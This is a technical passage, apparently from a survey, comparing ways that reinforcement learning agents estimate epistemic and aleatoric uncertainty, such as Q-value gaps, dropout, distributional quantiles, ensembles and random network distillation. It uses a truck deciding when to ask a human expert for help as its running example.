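With two actions, maximum probability, margin and entropy always rank states identically, so they have the same AUROC. Their rankings can differ when there are three or more actions. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 are more uncertain than 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 by margin, but less uncertain by entropy (0.69 against 1.04). All three scores fail on the truck's two states for the same reason.

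The maximum logit and the energy differ between the top two rows of the table, even though both rows describe the same policy. This extra sensitivity might help detect novelty, but the policy gradient gives no reason to expect it. Adding 8 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the components of the gradient with respect to a state's logits always sum to zero, so the overall level of the logits is another by-product of training.

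### Deep Q-networks and the temporal-difference error

A deep Q-network outputs one number per action and has no probabilities to misread. Training makes the square of the temporal-difference error as small as possible:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta'}(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a),$$

where $\theta'$ is an older copy of the weights that the algorithm refreshes at intervals.

The obvious score to use is the gap between the best and second-best Q-values. Where the estimates are accurate, this gap is what the agent would lose by taking the second-best action. A small gap in a familiar state means the choice hardly matters, which is a reason not to ask. In an unfamiliar state, the gap is as unreliable as the estimates behind it. A truck trained only with slow cars might assign Q-values of 8 to "go" and 1 to "stop" when facing a fast car. The gap of 7 looks decisive even if going would return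 −4.

The temporal-difference error looks more promising, since it measures how wrong a prediction was. Averaged over many visits, though, its square has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \mathrm{Var}(\text{target}) + \big(\mathbb{E}[\text{target}] - Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2 .$$

*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* explains that the variance of the target is aleatoric, so only the other term would shrink with more learning. In state A earlier, for example, an action ends the task with an even chance of returning 1 or 9. An agent that has correctly learned the average, 5, will always have a squared error of 16. An agent that predicts 5 for an action that always returns 1 also has a squared error of 16, but a little practice would remove it.

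This confusion already causes trouble during training. Prioritised experience replay, a standard technique, stores past transitions and trains most often on those with the largest errors, so it keeps replaying noisy transitions even when the agent can learn nothing more from them. Curiosity-driven exploration has the same weakness when it rewards an agent for finding large errors. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) addresses this by multiplying the error by the variance across an ensemble of predictors.

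A small temporal-difference error doesn't show that the agent's value estimate is accurate either, because the target includes the agent's own estimate for the next state. With no immediate reward and $\gamma = 0.95$, an estimate of 4.75 now and 5 one step later gives an error of zero, even if both states lead to a certain crash.

An agent cannot use the error $\delta$ to decide whether to ask for help with the action that produced it, because computing $\delta$ requires the reward and the next state, which arrive only after the action. The truck acts once a second, so by the time an error showed that pulling out was a mistake, the truck would already be in the intersection. A run of large errors could still justify handing over later decisions, provided that the agent receives rewards in use.

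### Dropout in policy networks

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, an agent needs several predictions that can disagree. Dropout, which switches off a random set of units each time the network runs, is a cheap way to get them from one policy. Over $K$ runs with action probabilities $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ and average $\bar\pi$, the disagreement is

$$I = H(\bar\pi) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(\pi_k).$$

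This handles the familiar tie. If every run gives 50% to each action, the disagreement is $I = 0.69 - 0.69 = 0$. If half of the runs are sure of "stop" and half are sure of "go", the average is the same but $I = 0.69$. It does not handle the fast car, because when every run produces logits near 8 and 0, the disagreement is close to zero and the agent goes.

Training a policy with dropout is difficult because the agent picks an action with some units switched off, then the update recomputes that action's probability with other units switched off. An action that was likely under one set can be almost impossible under another, and the logarithm of its probability then dominates the gradient. Hausknecht and Wagener addressed this by storing the set of units with each action and reusing it in the update. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, dropping 10% of units reduced A2C's performance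 to nothing and PPO's to 61% of the level without dropout. Reusing the stored sets raised these to 77% and 95%. In the Atari game Breakout, however, with half of the units dropped, the fix lowered PPO's performance from 53% to 28%. These experiments measured learning performance and did not test disagreement between sets of units as a measure of uncertainty.

Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, did test this. Their PPO agents drive simulated cars on maps from the Waymo dataset, with dropout in a layer that the actor and critic share. The uncertainty score is the actor's disagreement $I$ plus the standard deviation of the critic's value over five runs. In 113,000 drives on maps held out from training, 1.01% of the drives in the lowest-scoring tenth ended in a collision, off the road or short of the goal, compared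 with 14.96% in the highest-scoring tenth.

They also converted the score into a probability of failure, using a curve fitted on training maps, and the predicted and actual rates differed by only 1.4 percentage points on average. The spread between the tenths is stronger evidence, since a constant forecast can also be well calibrated. The score identifies difficult situations, but failure rates on maps from the same dataset can't show why they are difficult. A crowded junction, for example, can be hard because the policy lacks practice there or because other drivers are unpredictable.

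Dropout alone cut the share of these agents' drives that reached the goal without a collision from 99.29% to 98.50%. The full method also rewarded half of the cars in training for raising their neighbours' uncertainty, which brought the share up to 99.41%.

*When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) uses dropout to decide when a PPO agent should consult a language model. The agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes. On new layouts of the size it trained on, it asked on 0% to 59% of steps, depending on the language model and the grid. On smaller grids, where PPO alone almost never reached the goal, it asked on every step.

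The trigger doesn't detect unfamiliarity alone, because it adds $I$ to the average entropy of the runs. By the formula above, the sum is $H(\bar\pi)$, the entropy of the averaged policy, so a familiar tie would still set it off. Monteiro and colleagues also tuned the threshold in 22 separate searches, so the request rates don't come from one common threshold. Moves on their grid always have the intended effect, so there is no randomness in the environment that could be mistaken for ignorance.

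### Evidential critics

An evidential network outputs a distribution over possible answers in a single run. Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization*, gave PPO a critic of this kind. For each state it outputs a mean value and three further numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (no relation to the symbols above), and the variance splits into

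$$\underbrace{\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The number $\nu$ behaves like a count of observations, so the epistemic part should shrink as the agent gains experience.

Akgül and colleagues tested the evidential critic on simulated walking robots whose world kept changing. In one set of tasks, the friction of the floor changed every 500,000 steps. In the other, some leg joints gradually lost their strength and recovered it. Ordinary PPO reached an average final return of 2,475 with changing friction and 2,310 with weakened joints. The evidential critic raised these to 2,790 and 2,881, and the best versions, which also used the variance to direct exploration, reached 3,120 and 3,074. So the critic helps an agent keep learning, but the researchers did not check whether its uncertainties were calibrated.

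There is reason to doubt the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because different splits can produce the same forecast of the return. With $\alpha = 2$, $\nu = 3$ and $\beta = 12$, the aleatoric part is 12 and the epistemic part is 4. With the same $\alpha$ but $\nu = 1/3$ and $\beta = 4$, they are 4 and 12. Since the forecasts are identical, the part of the training loss that measures fit to the data is also identical for any outcome. The penalty terms in the loss and whatever the network carries over from other states therefore determine whether the uncertainty is attributed mostly to noise or mostly to ignorance. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the technique to search results, cites formal proofs that minimising an evidential loss does not yield a proper representation of epistemic uncertainty, and treats the output as a useful heuristic.

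Some designs nevertheless act on it. In *SEVI* (2026), a method for robots that learn in the real world, an evidential critic estimates the risk of breaking a safety constraint. A recovery policy takes over if the predicted risk or the epistemic uncertainty is too high. Because these conditions are separate, a well-understood danger still triggers the switch.

### Several critics or several policies

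The remaining option is to train more than one network. *Dual-Gated Epistemic Time-Dilation* (2026) gives its agents two critics with different starting weights and uses the difference between their values as the signal. It argues that frequent visits pull both critics to the true value, while in unfamiliar states they "fundamentally disagree". Frequent visits do bring the critics closer together, but they may still agree in unfamiliar states despite their different starting weights, because both learn from the same experience and targets.

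*BCPPO* (2026) trains an ensemble of critics to predict costs in PPO. It proves that the measured variance approaches a true value as the ensemble grows, but only if the critics are independent, and it notes that critics with shared data and targets are not. Even for independent critics, the proof does not establish that the variance detects unfamiliar states. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses critic variance to detect such states, but cautions that variance alone does not distinguish noise from a real shift.

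Comparing several separately trained policies brings back the problem of ties. When two actions are equally good, the policy gradient favors neither, so one policy may settle on "stop" and another on "go". Their disagreement $I$ is then 0.69 in a state that both have mastered. Critics wouldn't disagree there, since the return is the same either way, and a large enough entropy bonus would bring both policies back to a 50% probability for each action.

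## Distributional agents

A distributional agent learns how likely each possible return is, whereas a deep Q-network or a critic predicts only the average. It usually still takes the action with the highest mean return, but its output also includes the spread around that mean, and this spread could serve as a trigger score.

### Learning quantiles

QR-DQN, a widely used distributional agent, describes the return of each action with $N$ numbers, $q_1,\dots,q_N$, called quantiles. Each has a level $\tau_i$, and training should move $q_i$ to the point that a share $\tau_i$ of returns fall below. With two quantiles, the levels are 0.25 and 0.75. The training objective is the quantile-regression loss:

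$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_z\big[\rho_{\tau_i}(z-q_i)\big], \qquad \rho_\tau(u) = u\,\big(\tau - \mathbb{1}[u<0]\big).$$

Here $z$ is a sampled return, and $\mathbb{1}[u<0]$ is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. At level 0.75, the loss is 0.75 for each point the estimate falls below the return and 0.25 for each point above it. The average loss is smallest when three quarters of the returns lie below the estimate.

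The samples come from a distributional version of the temporal-difference target:

$$r + \gamma Z(s',a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}[Z(s',a')],$$

where $Z(s',a')$ is a random return drawn from the distribution predicted for the next state. If the reward is 0, $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the next state's quantiles are 1 and 9, the targets are 0.95 and 8.55.

Two other common agents differ mainly in how they represent the distribution. C51 fixes a grid of possible returns and learns a probability for each. An implicit quantile network (IQN) takes the level $\tau$ as an extra input and outputs the quantile at that level.

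### Spread in familiar states

In state A from the first section, where the return is 1 or 9 with equal probability, the two quantiles should converge to 1 and 9. Their variance is then 16, the true variance of the return. If an action always returns 5, both quantiles should converge to 5, with a variance of zero. With enough data, the spread of one network's quantiles therefore estimates aleatoric uncertainty, as *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* also notes.

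Deep networks can fall well short of this even in states they reach during normal play. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) tested QR-DQN, C51 and IQN on three simplified Atari games. Prasad looked for states where the network predicted that the two best actions differed in risk, apart from any difference in mean return, then restarted the game from each state 2,000 times per action and compared the actual returns with the predictions.

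The restarts refuted between 40% and 95% of the largest predicted differences in risk (the top 2% of states), depending on the agent and the game. They confirmed none of the differences that QR-DQN predicted in 735 states, and the predicted and actual differences were essentially uncorrelated. In some Breakout states, the network predicted a wide spread of returns even though the ball was already lost and all 2,000 restarts gave the same return.

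The method can detect real risk. Prasad also built a corridor where the agent repeatedly chooses between a certain reward and a coin flip with the same mean, and can see the size of each gamble. In this corridor, the test confirmed the predicted difference in 143 of 147 states, and predictions correlated with the truth at 0.92. The same type of network can therefore learn risk accurately when the risk is clearly visible. Prasad attributes the errors in the games to training, in which the targets come from the network's own changing predictions.

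These results cast doubt on using the spread of predicted returns to choose the safer action. In the states with the largest predicted differences in risk between two actions, QR-DQN's estimate of the worst tenth of returns identified the safer action 81% of the time in Breakout but only 34% in Seaquest. Choosing the action with the higher mean was right 44% and 63% of the time, respectively. However, picking the largest predicted differences also picks the largest errors, and the results don't measure how accurate the predicted variance of a single action is across all states.

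### Errors that look like risk

In an unfamiliar state, the training data do not constrain the predicted quantiles. Suppose the truck meets a fast car and going would certainly return −4. One network might predict quantiles of −4 and 8, with a variance of 36, although the outcome is not random. Another might predict 8 and 8, with a variance of zero.

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raised this objection to using the spread of one network, even as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. They treat the trained network as one draw from the many networks that would be plausible given the data. Let $q_{m,i}$ be quantile $i$ of network $m$, and let $\mu_m$ be that network's mean. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the quantiles after averaging each one over the networks, and they prove that a single network's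 variance is too high on average. Their proof amounts to the identity

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m\big[\mathrm{Var}_i(q_{m,i})\big]}_{\text{average spread of one network}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_m[q_{m,i}]\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_m(q_{m,i}-\mu_m)\big]}_{\text{errors in shape}} .$$

The last term includes only errors that change the shape of the distribution. If a network overestimates every quantile by 12, its spread doesn't change. A single network's spread therefore includes only part of the agent's ignorance, and that part looks like risk.

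Clements and colleagues tested the effect of this bias on a small grid beside a cliff. Walking along the ledge has a higher expected return (4.8) than the safe path (a certain 4), but carries a 5% chance that the wind blows the agent off. Two cautious agents subtracted half of the estimated standard deviation from each action's value. One estimated it from the spread of its own learned quantiles, and the other used a corrected estimate. The first agent overestimated the noise, took longer to find the safe path and fell more often during training than the second.

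How a network represents its distribution also affects the spread it predicts in states the agent has not visited. In *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan, 2023), agents explored a grid without rewards by always taking, for example, the action with the highest predicted variance. How much of the grid they explored depended strongly on whether the network learned quantiles or probabilities for a fixed set of returns. With no rewards, the true variance was zero everywhere, so any spread that guided the agents came from the networks.

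### Disagreement between several distributional networks

The remedy is to train several distributional networks and compare them. Clements and colleagues split the variance over all quantiles of all networks into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{m,i}(q_{m,i}) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_m[q_{m,i}]\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_m(q_{m,i})\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

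The epistemic part takes the variance between networks at each quantile and averages it over the quantiles. It can be called quantile disagreement. Hoel and colleagues instead use the variance between the networks' mean returns, $\mathrm{Var}_m(\mu_m)$, or mean disagreement. Two networks with two quantiles each are enough to show the difference:

| Network 1 | Network 2 | Aleatoric part | Quantile disagreement | Mean disagreement |
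|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 10 and 10 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 0 and 10 | 5 and 5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 0 |

When both networks predict that the outcome could be either 0 or 10, the spread in their predictions reflects randomness in the outcome. When one predicts 0 with certainty and the other predicts 10 with certainty, all of the variance comes from a lack of knowledge, and neither network's prediction has any spread on its own.

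In the bottom row, one network predicts 0 for the lower quantile and 10 for the upper one, while the other predicts 5 for both. The variance is 6.25 at each quantile, so the quantile disagreement is 6.25. Both networks' means are 5, so the mean disagreement is zero, even though only one network predicts that the action's return will vary.

Quantile disagreement exceeds mean disagreement by the "errors in shape" term in the identity above. If the networks' errors shift all quantiles by the same amount, the two measures are equal. If the errors in the $N$ quantiles are independent, mean disagreement is $1/N$ of quantile disagreement, or 2% with fifty quantiles. The choice of measure can therefore change a trigger score by a large factor.

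The choice of aleatoric estimate to pair with each measure also matters. In the bottom row, the total variance is 12.5, which Clements and colleagues divide equally into 6.25 and 6.25. The law of total variance from the first section divides it into 12.5 within the networks and 0 between their means. Hoel and colleagues pair the variance of the averaged quantiles, 6.25, with the mean disagreement, 0, which omits half of the total. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a paper on electricity grids, pairs the average variance within networks, 12.5, with a measure equal to quantile disagreement, 6.25, and so counts 6.25 twice. Pairs that mix terms from the two divisions can still work as two separate triggers, but they don't give the share of uncertainty that comes from ignorance.

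(With only two networks, Clements and colleagues use a version of quantile disagreement that gives 50 and 12.5 in the lower two rows. The doubling corrects for the fact that two samples tend to understate the variance of the population they come from. A threshold chosen for one version would be wrong for the other.)

For an agent that chooses actions by their mean return, mean disagreement is a better basis for requesting help than quantile disagreement. In the bottom row, learning which network is right would not change the value of the action. Quantile disagreement could still reveal an unfamiliar state in which the means match, but it may also cause needless requests in familiar states. Prasad retrained the same agent from different starting weights and found that where the original network predicted a large difference in risk, the new networks typically predicted one only about 4% as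 large. Errors that vary this much between networks would raise quantile disagreement even in states where the agent has had plenty of practice.

The shape of the return distribution matters for an agent that avoids risk. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) compares networks by their average over the worst returns. In the bottom row, the averages over the worst half are 0 and 5, so the score, which is their variance, is 6.25. A simulated car used this score during training to decide when to ask an expert for advice, alongside a separate trigger for aleatoric uncertainty. In the densest traffic, the trained car succeeded on 61% of drives, against 58% when the score compared whole distributions, but the difference is within the variation between runs.

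Adding networks doesn't necessarily fix the risk estimate itself. When Prasad averaged the quantiles of five networks, restarts still showed that 81%, 98% and 57% of the largest predicted differences in the three games were wrong, compared with 95%, 100% and 95% for a single network.

### Diverse projections

Ignorance shows up only as disagreement between networks, so it helps if they extrapolate differently. Zanger and colleagues get this difference by combining networks that use different projections. A projection is the step that fits a target distribution into the form a network can store. If the return is certain to be 3.4, a quantile network can place every quantile at 3.4, but a network with a grid of whole numbers has to put 60% of the probability on 3 and 40% on 4.

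Their agent, PE-DQN, combines both kinds of network and measures disagreement with the 1-Wasserstein distance, the average absolute gap between matching quantiles. The distance between the predictions "0 and 10" and "5 and 5" is 5. This distance is never smaller than the gap between the means, which is zero here.

The networks learn from a shared target, a blend of their own predictions for the next state. They can therefore match the target perfectly, and agree with each other, while the target itself is wrong. To account for this, Zanger and colleagues add up the disagreement that lies ahead:

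$$b(s,a) = w(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[b(s',a')\big],$$

where $w(s,a)$ is the disagreement about the current action. If the networks agree now but disagree by 4 at the next step and by nothing afterwards, $b$ is $0.95 \times 4 = 3.8$. Under idealised conditions, they prove that the same recursion, with the exact one-step error in place of $w$, gives an upper limit on the distance to the distribution that training would eventually reach.

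In deep sea, a grid where only one sequence of moves leads to the reward, $w$ fell in states the agent had visited often. The sum $b$ stayed high at the starting point because the agent had not yet explored the states beyond it. Using $w$ to trigger requests for help would suit an agent that should ask when it reaches an unfamiliar state. An agent using $b$ could ask earlier, while the expert still has time to steer it away, but it would also ask in familiar states that merely lead to unfamiliar ones.

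Zanger and colleagues tested the method only as a guide to exploration. PE-DQN used four networks, two of them to estimate $b$, while the competing ensembles used at least twenty on the deep sea grids and at least ten in a 3D maze. On the grids, which were as large as 100 by 100, PE-DQN roughly halved the median number of episodes without reward. Pairs of networks with the same projection did worse, as did a version that trained the networks independently and used only $w$. In the maze, PE-DQN was the only method to find the goal in all ten runs of all three versions.

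Using different projections makes deferral harder because the networks never agree completely. For the certain return of 3.4, the distance between the two fully trained networks is 0.48, and more data won't reduce it. A finer grid would reduce the distance, and comparing only the means would eliminate it, since both are 3.4. A threshold on the distance must be higher than this permanent disagreement, which can differ from state to state.

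### Triggering caution with a single network

A single distributional network is better suited to triggering caution than requests for help. Hoel and colleagues, for example, stop a truck before an intersection when the variance of its predicted return is too high. Abouelazm and colleagues tried a similar rule but averaged the quantiles over several networks. Their car braked to a stop when the variance among its worst predicted returns exceeded a level that only 10% of validation cases had reached. In fairly dense traffic, the rule raised the share of successful drives from 74% to 76%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs.

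Braking is a sensible response to the hidden car, but a wide spread of predicted returns doesn't indicate whether an expert would know more than the agent. Before using the spread even to decide when the agent should be cautious, developers should compare it with actual returns in the states where it would change the agent's decision, as Prasad did.

A narrow spread of predicted returns is no evidence that the predictions are accurate. If the network predicts returns of 8 and 8 for pulling out in front of the fast car, the variance is zero, so the truck pulls out without asking for help.

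## Ensembles of value networks

Disagreement between value networks is a useful trigger score only if training brings the networks together in familiar states and leaves them apart elsewhere.

### Bootstrapped DQN

Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, turned the deep Q-network into an ensemble of $K$ value estimates, called heads. Their agent for Atari games has ten heads on top of shared layers that process the image. It learns as follows:

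1. Each head gets its own random starting weights.
2. At the start of an episode, the agent picks one head at random. It takes the action that this head values most until the episode ends.
3. The agent stores each transition with a mask, a list of $K$ zeros and ones that determines which heads may learn from it. Each entry is 1 with probability $p$.
4. Head $k$ trains on the transitions that its mask allows. In the simplest form, its target is $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k^-(s',a')$, where $Q_k^-$ is an older copy of the same head.

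Following one random head is a form of Thompson sampling, and its purpose is exploration. To decide when to ask for help, the agent can instead choose the action with the highest average value, $\bar Q(s,a)$, and compute the variance between heads for that action:

$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(Q_k(s,a)-\bar Q(s,a)\big)^2 .$$

Suppose a truck's ensemble has four heads, and when the truck meets the fast car they value "go" at 8, 5, −1 and −4. The mean is 2 and the variance is 22.5. For the hidden car, where going returns 8 or −4 with equal chance, the heads' values after long practice are 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 2.0, with a variance of 0.005. With a variance threshold of 1, the truck asks for help only with the fast car. Each head predicts the average return, so with enough data the heads agree even when the outcome is random.

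Osband and colleagues suggest a different score: how the votes split when each head picks its preferred action. They write that this lets the agent "know what it doesn't know". In their Atari games, all the heads agreed at crucial decision points but differed at less important ones. The vote can therefore split in a familiar state where several actions are about equally good, just as separately trained policies can disagree there, while the variance of the Q-values stays low.

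### How data brings agreement

The heads start with different weights and train on different samples of the data. More data should reduce the effect of both differences, because each new transition limits the values that a head can predict without error, and the samples become more alike on average. If each head averaged the returns in its own half of the data, the variance between heads for the hidden car would be about $36/n$ after $n$ visits, or 3.6 after ten visits and 0.036 after a thousand.

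If all heads train on the same data, their disagreement does not reflect the noise in a small sample. Suppose the truck has passed the hidden car three times, with returns of 8, 8 and −4. Heads that share all three returns all learn an average of 4, although the true average is 2. Heads with different samples might learn 8, 2 or −4, and this disagreement correctly indicates that three visits are too few to estimate the average.

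Osband and colleagues nevertheless set $p = 1$ on Atari, so every head trained on every transition, because the value of $p$ made little difference to the scores. They offer several reasons for this, including that each head has its own targets and that these games are deterministic, so one observation of a transition is enough. In an earlier test on noisy data, they found that training on different samples was essential for meaningful uncertainty estimates. Developers of an agent for a noisy environment should therefore test the Atari setting before adopting it.

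Shared layers also reduce diversity. If the common layers of the truck's network respond the same way to 25 m/s and 15 m/s, every head receives the same input for both cars, and the heads will agree about the fast one. Sharing is attractive because it requires little extra computation. Osband and colleagues' ten heads increased training time by less than 20%.

The networks in a small ensemble can also agree by chance. If independently trained networks' predictions are normally distributed, the sample variance of two networks, corrected for sample size, will be less than a tenth of the true variance about 25% of the time. With ten networks, the chance is below one in 2,000. Osband and colleagues found that a few heads gave most of the benefit for exploration, but an exploring agent can occasionally overlook an unfamiliar state, while a truck that fails to ask for help when it should may not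 get another chance.

### Independent and shared targets

Many ensemble methods train all their networks towards the same target, often an estimate kept low to guard against overestimation. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that sharing a target can ruin the ensemble's uncertainty estimates.

Suppose an action brings no immediate reward and leads to a state missing from the data. Two networks value that state at 8 and −4, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. With independent targets, the networks train towards 7.6 and −3.8, so once they fit their targets, the variance for the current action is about 32. With a shared target, such as the average of 1.9, both networks learn the same number and the variance is zero, even though they disagree about the next state.

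Ghasemipour and colleagues prove a general version for infinitely wide networks that learn from a fixed set of transitions. Let $d_i$ list the differences that network $i$ retains from its starting weights after fitting one round of targets, with one entry per transition. A matrix $B$ adds up how these differences affect one another over later steps. A cautious agent subtracts the standard deviation between networks from its value estimates, and the total amount subtracted is

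$$\underbrace{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_i\big[(B\,d_i)^2\big]}}_{\text{independent targets}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{B\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_i\big[d_i^2\big]}}_{\text{shared targets}} .$$

With independent targets, each network's differences propagate backwards through time and accumulate in the spread between networks. A shared target is the same for every network, so it adds no variance. The variance between networks therefore stays at $\mathbb{E}_i[d_i^2]$ in every round and reflects only one step of differences.

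Shared targets can even turn the penalty for uncertainty into a bonus, because $B$ may contain negative numbers. If it gives a state's own spread of 1 a weight of 1, and another state's spread of 4 a weight of −0.5, the amount subtracted is $1 - 2 = -1$, so the agent raises its estimate by 1 because it is uncertain. This can't happen with independent targets, since a standard deviation is never negative. In 1,000 simulations with linear models and random data, 221 produced a bonus for at least one state and action.

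Ghasemipour and colleagues used a small experiment to illustrate what independent targets measure. An agent moves steadily right along a line from −1 to 1, with a reward near the right end, and they removed all data between −0.33 and 0.33. The 64 networks agreed closely to the right of this gap. They disagreed inside it and also to its left, despite having plenty of data there, because the agent would still have to cross the gap. Pessimistic shared targets gave a similar lower limit on the values in this simple case.

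Shared targets failed completely on a harder task, in which a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to cross a maze from recordings of other journeys. Independent targets worked, although the two programs differed by only two lines of code. On the two tasks with the largest maze, 64 independent networks scored 73 and 71, four scored 47 and 58, and the best earlier method scored 40 and 48. The extra networks made no noticeable difference on easier walking tasks with less varied data.

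Compared with a single network, the 64 separate networks trained at 11% of the speed and 64 heads on shared layers trained at 88%, but the heads failed on the mazes under most settings. These scores measure how well an agent learns when it avoids uncertain actions, so they are only indirect evidence that the same variance would be a good trigger for asking for help.

### Loss of diversity in larger networks

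*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes how adding networks can reduce disagreement. Suppose the value estimates of single networks have a variance of 16 in an unfamiliar state. If developers average the networks in groups of four, the variance between the group averages is 4, and it approaches zero as the groups grow. Averaging hides the differences inside each group, even though the agent has learned nothing new about the state.

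Kirsch trained 24 image classifiers and grouped them in this way. As the groups grew, they disagreed far less on unfamiliar images, and the AUROC for detecting those images slowly fell. Kirsch measured disagreement with the quantity $I$ from the section on policy-gradient agents. Franc and Paplham prove that $I$ is the best score for deciding when to decline to answer under cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers.

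A single wide network may behave like an ensemble, because its later layers average over many units. In Kirsch's tests on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less but were equally accurate, and the AUROC for telling digits from pictures of clothing rose slightly. Their disagreement still separated the two kinds of image well, but its values were smaller, so a threshold chosen for a small network could be too high for a large one.

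Those networks were classifiers, but Ghasemipour and colleagues saw a similar effect in value networks. They increased the networks' width from 32 to 32,768 units on the line with the gap. With a weight scaling common in theoretical work, the variance became very small. With another scaling, which lets wide networks keep learning new features, even the widest networks disagreed in the right places. How quickly an ensemble loses diversity therefore depends on both the size of its networks and how they learn.

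### Ensembles from a single network

Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute for an ensemble that requires less compute. It runs one value network several times with dropout and uses the variance of the outputs as its score. But this variance doesn't have to shrink as data accumulates. For example, if a network has a single unit that dropout switches off half of the time, and an action always returns 4, the training error is smallest when the network outputs 4 with the unit on. The output is necessarily 0 with the unit off, so the variance is 4 whether the agent has tried the action ten times or ten million times. A larger network can reduce this variance by spreading the prediction across its units, but the number of observations still does not determine how far it falls.

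The variance can also be too small. When Osband and colleagues fitted a dropout network to twenty noisy points, its uncertainty fell to almost zero near the data, despite the noise and the small sample. In a gap between the points, its average prediction lay far outside the range of the data. Osband and colleagues also object that dropout does not carry uncertainty back through time consistently, because a network with one random set of units learns from a target computed with another set. In bootstrapped DQN, each head learns from its own earlier estimates.

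*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) turns one trained network into an ensemble whose members are made to agree on familiar data. To create each member, the method randomly changes the weights of one layer, then refits the next layer so that its outputs on familiar inputs stay almost the same. The members can disagree on an unfamiliar input if the refitted layer no longer compensates for the change, but they will still agree if it does. Quint warns that a shift in the data need not raise the uncertainty. The tests covered image and text classifiers and models that predict a robot's movements, but no value networks.

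Agents that plan ahead already have another source of disagreement. Besides a value function $\hat v$, they learn a model of the environment, which predicts rewards and next states. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, use the model to look $k$ steps ahead and then apply the value function:

$$\hat v^{k}(s) = \hat r_1 + \gamma \hat r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}\hat r_k + \gamma^k\, \hat v(\hat s_k).$$

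Each $k$ gives another estimate of the same value. If the model and the value function were both correct, all the estimates would be equal, so their standard deviation can serve as a score. Suppose the value function gives 5 for the current state, while the model predicts no reward and a next state worth 2. The estimate for $k=0$ is 5 and the estimate for $k=1$ is 1.9, so the model, the value function, or both must be wrong. This score requires no extra training, unlike the more common approach of comparing several models of the environment.

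Filos and colleagues left one corner of a small grid out of the training data. With one step of lookahead, the inconsistency was concentrated near that corner, and with more steps it spread to states further away. Inconsistency does not reveal errors that the model and the value function share. If both treat the fast car as a slow one, every estimate is wrong by a similar amount, so the inconsistency is low. Inconsistency can also stay high in familiar states, however much data the agent collects, if the model is too simple to represent the environment.

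### Random network distillation

With independent targets, the variance between value networks reflects uncertainty about the whole return. Random network distillation (RND) measures only the novelty of the current input. It uses a network $g$ with fixed random weights and trains another network, $u$, to reproduce its outputs on the familiar inputs. The score for an input $x$ is

$$\tfrac12\big(u(x)-g(x)\big)^2 .$$

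The outputs of $g$ are meaningless, but they are always the same for the same input. With enough training, $u$ can therefore match them even where the outcome of an action is random, so the score falls for the hidden car. For the fast car, $u$ has never trained on the correct output and probably gets it wrong. According to *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger, 2026), this error corresponds to the variance of an ordinary ensemble when the networks are infinitely wide.

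An agent can cover the whole return by treating the RND errors as rewards and learning their discounted sum with temporal-difference learning. But the agent trains only on transitions in its data, where the errors are small, so the sum leaves out the error for an action it has never tried, which may be large. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White, 2025) makes the same point about exploration, where the estimate for an action rises only after the agent has taken it.

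### Universal Value-Function Uncertainties

Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, change what the network $u$ has to learn, so that its error covers the whole return. Their method, UVU, again starts with a fixed random network $g$, but it uses $g$ to generate an artificial reward for each transition:

$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\, g(s',a').$$

Here $a'$ is the action that the policy would take in the next state. In the discounted sum of these rewards along a path, each term $\gamma g(s',a')$ cancels against the next reward, leaving only $g(s,a)$. The random network $g$ is therefore the correct value function for the artificial rewards. Temporal-difference learning trains the network $u$ to approximate this value function, and the score is its squared error, $(u(s,a)-g(s,a))^2$.

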